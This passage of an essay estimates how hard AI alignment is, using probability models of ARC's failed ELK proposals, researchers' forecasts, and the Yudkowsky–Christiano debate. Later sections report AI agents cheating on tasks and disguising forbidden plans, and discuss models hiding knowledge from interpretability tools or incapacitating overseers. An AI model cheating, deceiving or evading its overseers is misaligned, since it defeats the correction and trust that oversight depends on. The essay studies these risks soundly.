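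If you don't know the scale of the difficulty, it is reasonable to think that every doubling of effort has about the same chance of being the one that succeeds. This can't hold for ever, so you also need a guess at *X*, the most effort the problem could take. Suppose people have already spent *x* without success. On a logarithmic scale, the remaining range has length ln(*X*/*x*) and a doubling covers ln 2 of it, so:

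chance that doubling the effort solves the problem = ln 2 / ln(*X*/*x*)

| Most effort the problem could need | Chance that doubling the effort solves it |
|---|---|
| 4 times what people have spent | 50% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 15% |
| 1,000 times | 10% |
| 1,000,000 times | 5% |

Laplace's even odds correspond to the first row, where the problem can't need more than four times the effort so far. Someone who thinks alignment might need as much as a thousand times the effort so far should give the next doubling a 10% chance of solving it. The guess at *X* can be very rough, because raising it from a thousand to a million only halves that chance.

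In this model, each failed doubling of effort slightly raises the chance that the next one will succeed. If *X* started at 1,000 times *x* and you doubled the effort without success, *X* would be only 500 times what you had spent, and the next doubling would have an 11% chance of success. But it would also take twice as much effort as the last one.

All this assumes that a solution exists. A reader illustrated the problem by asking how long one should expect to practise a *Harry Potter* spell before it works. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model gives the chance of success only if success is possible, and said you should multiply that chance by the probability that it is possible.

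That probability should also fall as failures accumulate, though he doesn't think people need to calculate the change in practice. As an invented example, suppose you give a 50% chance that alignment is solvable, and think that if it is, the effort needed is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1,000,000 units. After 1,000 units without success, you have covered half of that scale, and the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.5), or 33%. The chance that the next doubling of effort succeeds is about 3%, and if it fails, the 33% becomes 31%. A long record of failure should therefore make people noticeably more pessimistic, but one more disappointing year shouldn't change their minds much.

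### What distorts the record

Both models treat the list of failures as a fair sample of what people can do, and it isn't.

Many of the attempts did not fail independently, because most of ARC's counterexamples rely on the same assumption, that honest translation can be much harder than simulating a human. If you treat the whole record as one failure caused by that assumption, Laplace's rule gives the next independent idea a one in three chance of success. This is too optimistic, since researchers have looked at many kinds of idea, but it shows how little you can infer from the number 197 by itself.

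ARC also rejected any proposal that failed in even one plausible case, so its list of failed proposals is weak evidence about whether developers will find a method that works in the case they actually face.

The estimate also depends on what counts as success. ARC gave 32 prizes to proposals that got past every counterexample it had listed so far. For *s* successes in *n* attempts, Laplace's rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). With 32 successes in 197 attempts, the chance that a new entry would force the breaker to find a new counterexample is 33/199, or about 17%. A researcher could reasonably use this figure to estimate the chance of progress, but not the chance of a finished method.

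People have spent very little effort on worst-case alignment compared with most famous open problems. ARC had two researchers when it announced ELK, and according to *Consider trying the ELK contest* it ran the contest mostly to find people to hire. When it advertised for more theorists later, ARC had a theory team of three permanent members. In the effort model, this is a reason to keep going. After *z* units of effort without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is:

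1/(*z* × ln(*X*/*z*))

If alignment could take up to 10,000 researcher-years, with each order of magnitude equally likely, the next researcher-year has about a 1.4% chance of success after 10 have failed, but only about a 0.04% chance after 1,000 have failed.

The list also grows quickly because a breaker needs only one bad case to refute a proposal, while a builder has to exclude all of them. ARC said that it could rule out virtually every algorithm it thought of without doing an experiment. If each contest entry took a week to write, all 197 would represent less than four years of one person's work, less than a mathematician might spend on a single serious attempt at an old conjecture. Effort therefore seems a better measure of difficulty than the number of attempts.

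This model has its own problems. Anthropic's study of automated researchers showed that AI agents can now make attempts very cheaply, so total effort may soon double many times. The model would then predict a solution fairly soon if one exists. But this depends on an hour of an agent's work being worth about an hour of a good theorist's, and on the agents recognizing when they have succeeded.

Other distortions make alignment look easier than it is. Researchers rarely publish ideas they drop on a hunch, so more ideas have failed than the record shows. Partial success can also mislead. Cotton-Barratt warns that when a research problem splits into smaller questions, one may contain nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others may bring a solution hardly any closer. The penalties that work only in the simplest version of ARC's counterexample may be progress of this limited kind.

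### How ARC's forecast turned out

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its own estimate before most of these failures. After *ARC is hiring!* (Christiano and Xu, 2021) advertised jobs in December, somebody asked how ARC differed from MIRI. ARC replied that most MIRI researchers probably considered ARC's worst-case goal unachievable without some philosophical breakthrough, and described itself as "perhaps" 50-50.

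It gave three reasons:

- There seemed to be many possible approaches.
- Nobody had clearly described a fundamental obstacle that would defeat them.
- Hardly anyone had worked on methods meant for the worst case.

It added that searching was worthwhile as long as it had a reasonable chance of success, because people would probably learn something from a failed search about why the problem is hard.

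The table lists this estimate with others from ARC's researchers. The estimates don't all concern the same goal, so they don't form a single series.

| When | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 25–50% | Christiano: finding a method with no plausible failure story |
| December 2021 | About 50% | ARC: finding a competitive method that works in every plausible situation |
| 2022, after about nine months of work | About 33% | Xu: solving the whole of ELK in the worst case |
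| 2026 | About 10% | ARC's executive director: achieving ARC's most ambitious goals in time |

Nobody has found a worst-case solution to ELK. A reader who later reviewed the report's announcement called ELK "still an open problem" and valued the work partly for showing people how quickly this kind of research moves. In 2023, the Alignment Research Center still used the ELK report to describe its agenda in *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*.

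Five years without a solution doesn't prove a 50% estimate wrong. If there was a 20% chance that somebody would have solved the problem by now, assuming it is solvable, the lack of a solution should lower the estimate only from 50% to 44%. To get from 50% to 33% on this evidence alone, someone would need to have expected a 50% chance of success within the period, assuming a solution existed. Xu gave his 33% after about nine months. He may have started from a lower figure than ARC's public one, or learned more from how the proposals failed than from the fact that they did.

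ARC's shorter-term forecast of significant progress by the end of 2022 was too optimistic. The two reasons for optimism that depended on the state of the problem also held up only partly. Some approaches are still unrefuted, and nobody has found a fundamental obstacle, but five years ago the lack of a known obstacle was less surprising because few people had looked for one.

A small prediction market is weak evidence that outsiders expected slow progress. In a July 2025 copy, *Will ELK still be a major problem by Oct 20, 2026* stood at 74% for "yes". Its creator decides the outcome personally. It would resolve to "no" if somebody solved the worst-case problem in a usable way, showed that ELK is easy in practice even for superhuman AI, or found a much simpler subproblem that researchers then switched to.

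### Why researchers disagree about the difficulty

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the most pessimistic researchers. They called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where "it" is a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's techniques.

Their pessimism depends little on how many proposals have failed. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky wrote that with unlimited retries, people would find out in a hundred years which clever ideas work. In the effort model's terms, he thinks *X* is finite. He doubts that people will get to spend that effort, because the first serious failure could kill everyone and because he expected about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group gaining that ability.

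Christiano has estimated the difficulty from a different record, the history of algorithmic problems. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* reports his view that many of these problems turn out to be either solvable within a hundred years or provably impossible, which inclines him to think AI safety problems are reasonably likely to be easy. He gave at least a one in three chance that people could solve AI safety on paper in advance.

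His comparison is questionable because algorithmic problems usually have exact statements and ELK doesn't. Even an exactly stated problem can stay open for a long time, as P versus NP has for more than fifty years. But a few years of work by a few researchers is a poor guide to what a large field would achieve, so it seems sensible to consider the record on algorithmic problems alongside the record on alignment.

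Christiano also thinks that people could avoid disaster without solving alignment on paper, because the problem might be milder than feared, experiments might be enough to deal with it, or developers might agree not to build the most dangerous systems. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. Someone can therefore think that worst-case alignment has an even chance of being impossible and still expect the future to go fairly well.

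In December 2022, he discussed how hard alignment is with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, which published the conversation. Alfour argued that researchers get little useful feedback because concepts like alignment are too abstract to divide into measurable parts. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail once AI systems use tools in the outside world. For example, a model that keeps notes on the internet might store knowledge there that tools for reading its network can't detect.

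Christiano disagreed about the feedback. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking in advance, in controlled settings, and measure whether a remedy worked. If AI systems that only pretend to be aligned turn out to be a real problem, he thought there was a better than even chance that researchers could study those the same way. He suggested choosing methods that have no particular reason to stop working just when AI becomes dangerous.

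Christiano also described a way for supervision to keep up with the AI it supervises. Developers would train one network both to propose plans and to judge them, so that whatever it learned for proposing would be available for judging. Both parts would get the same data, unlike in a plan by Jan Leike, another alignment researcher. Christiano still worried that the planning part might use knowledge that the judging part doesn't report. This is the ELK problem, so the failed proposals bear more directly on his optimism than on Yudkowsky's pessimism.

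A more recent argument for optimism works by induction. Developers already have models that seem well aligned, such as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. An aligned model can help align its successor. For most of its training, the successor will be less capable than its helper, so developers can instil good values early and then preserve them. If this works at every step, nobody has to align a powerful AI from scratch.

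People who accept that this might work still worry about the size of the steps. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, measuring 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some scale, the ratio between neighbours stays the same but the gap grows from 1 to 2 to 4. Supervision would get harder if its difficulty depends on the gap rather than the ratio, and researchers don't know which it depends on.

Small risks also add up. If each step has a 95% chance of preserving alignment, ten steps will all succeed only about 60% of the time. A record of successes deserves the same caution as a record of failures. After five good generations, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 6/7 chance that the next one will go well, but only a 6/11 chance that the next five all will.

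### Repaired failures and new ones

Evidence from real systems is now mixed. In the study by Chen and colleagues, AI agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour they worked on, but they also cheated in about 2.4% of their attempts. At that rate, similar agents given a million similar tasks would cheat about 24,000 times.

The repairs are evidence against the view that alignment is so hard that nothing works. They are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view, because he already expected developers could suppress problems in weaker systems. Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy or very hard, and that repairs like these had a 90% chance of working if it is easy and 70% if it is hard. Seeing them work should raise your estimate that it is easy from 50% to 56%.

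Most of the agents' cheating was crude. The few cases where an agent disguised a forbidden plan are more informative, because they are a mild form of the deception pessimists expect from more capable systems. They support Yudkowsky's prediction that such behaviour will appear. They also support Christiano's claim that people can observe it early, since Chen and colleagues caught it in a setting where it did little harm.

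In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky used deception to guess how many problems are still to come. If AIs start deceiving their programmers at about the time a typical problem of superintelligence appears, then about half of those problems will first appear later. The guess is rough, but it gives a reason not to treat a high rate of repair as a measure of how much of alignment people have solved, because the repairs cover only failures that have already appeared and that somebody can score.

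Christiano raised a related worry in the discussion with Alfour. If human judges train an AI not to overpower its overseers, the training may work only up to about human level. He thought this would be especially hard to test with language models, which have learned from human writing what human oversight is like.

He also described an experiment that he thought would persuade the leading companies. Researchers would set up a situation in which an AI can cheat but an overseer corrects it, then make the AI more capable. If the AI behaved well until it could incapacitate the overseer, then did so with no earlier failed attempts, good behaviour in weaker systems would be little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. That result would support the pessimists far more than the cheating that Chen and colleagues observed. If careful versions of the experiment kept finding clumsy early attempts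 instead, developers would have more reason to expect a warning before a serious failure and to trust fixes they had tested on weaker models.
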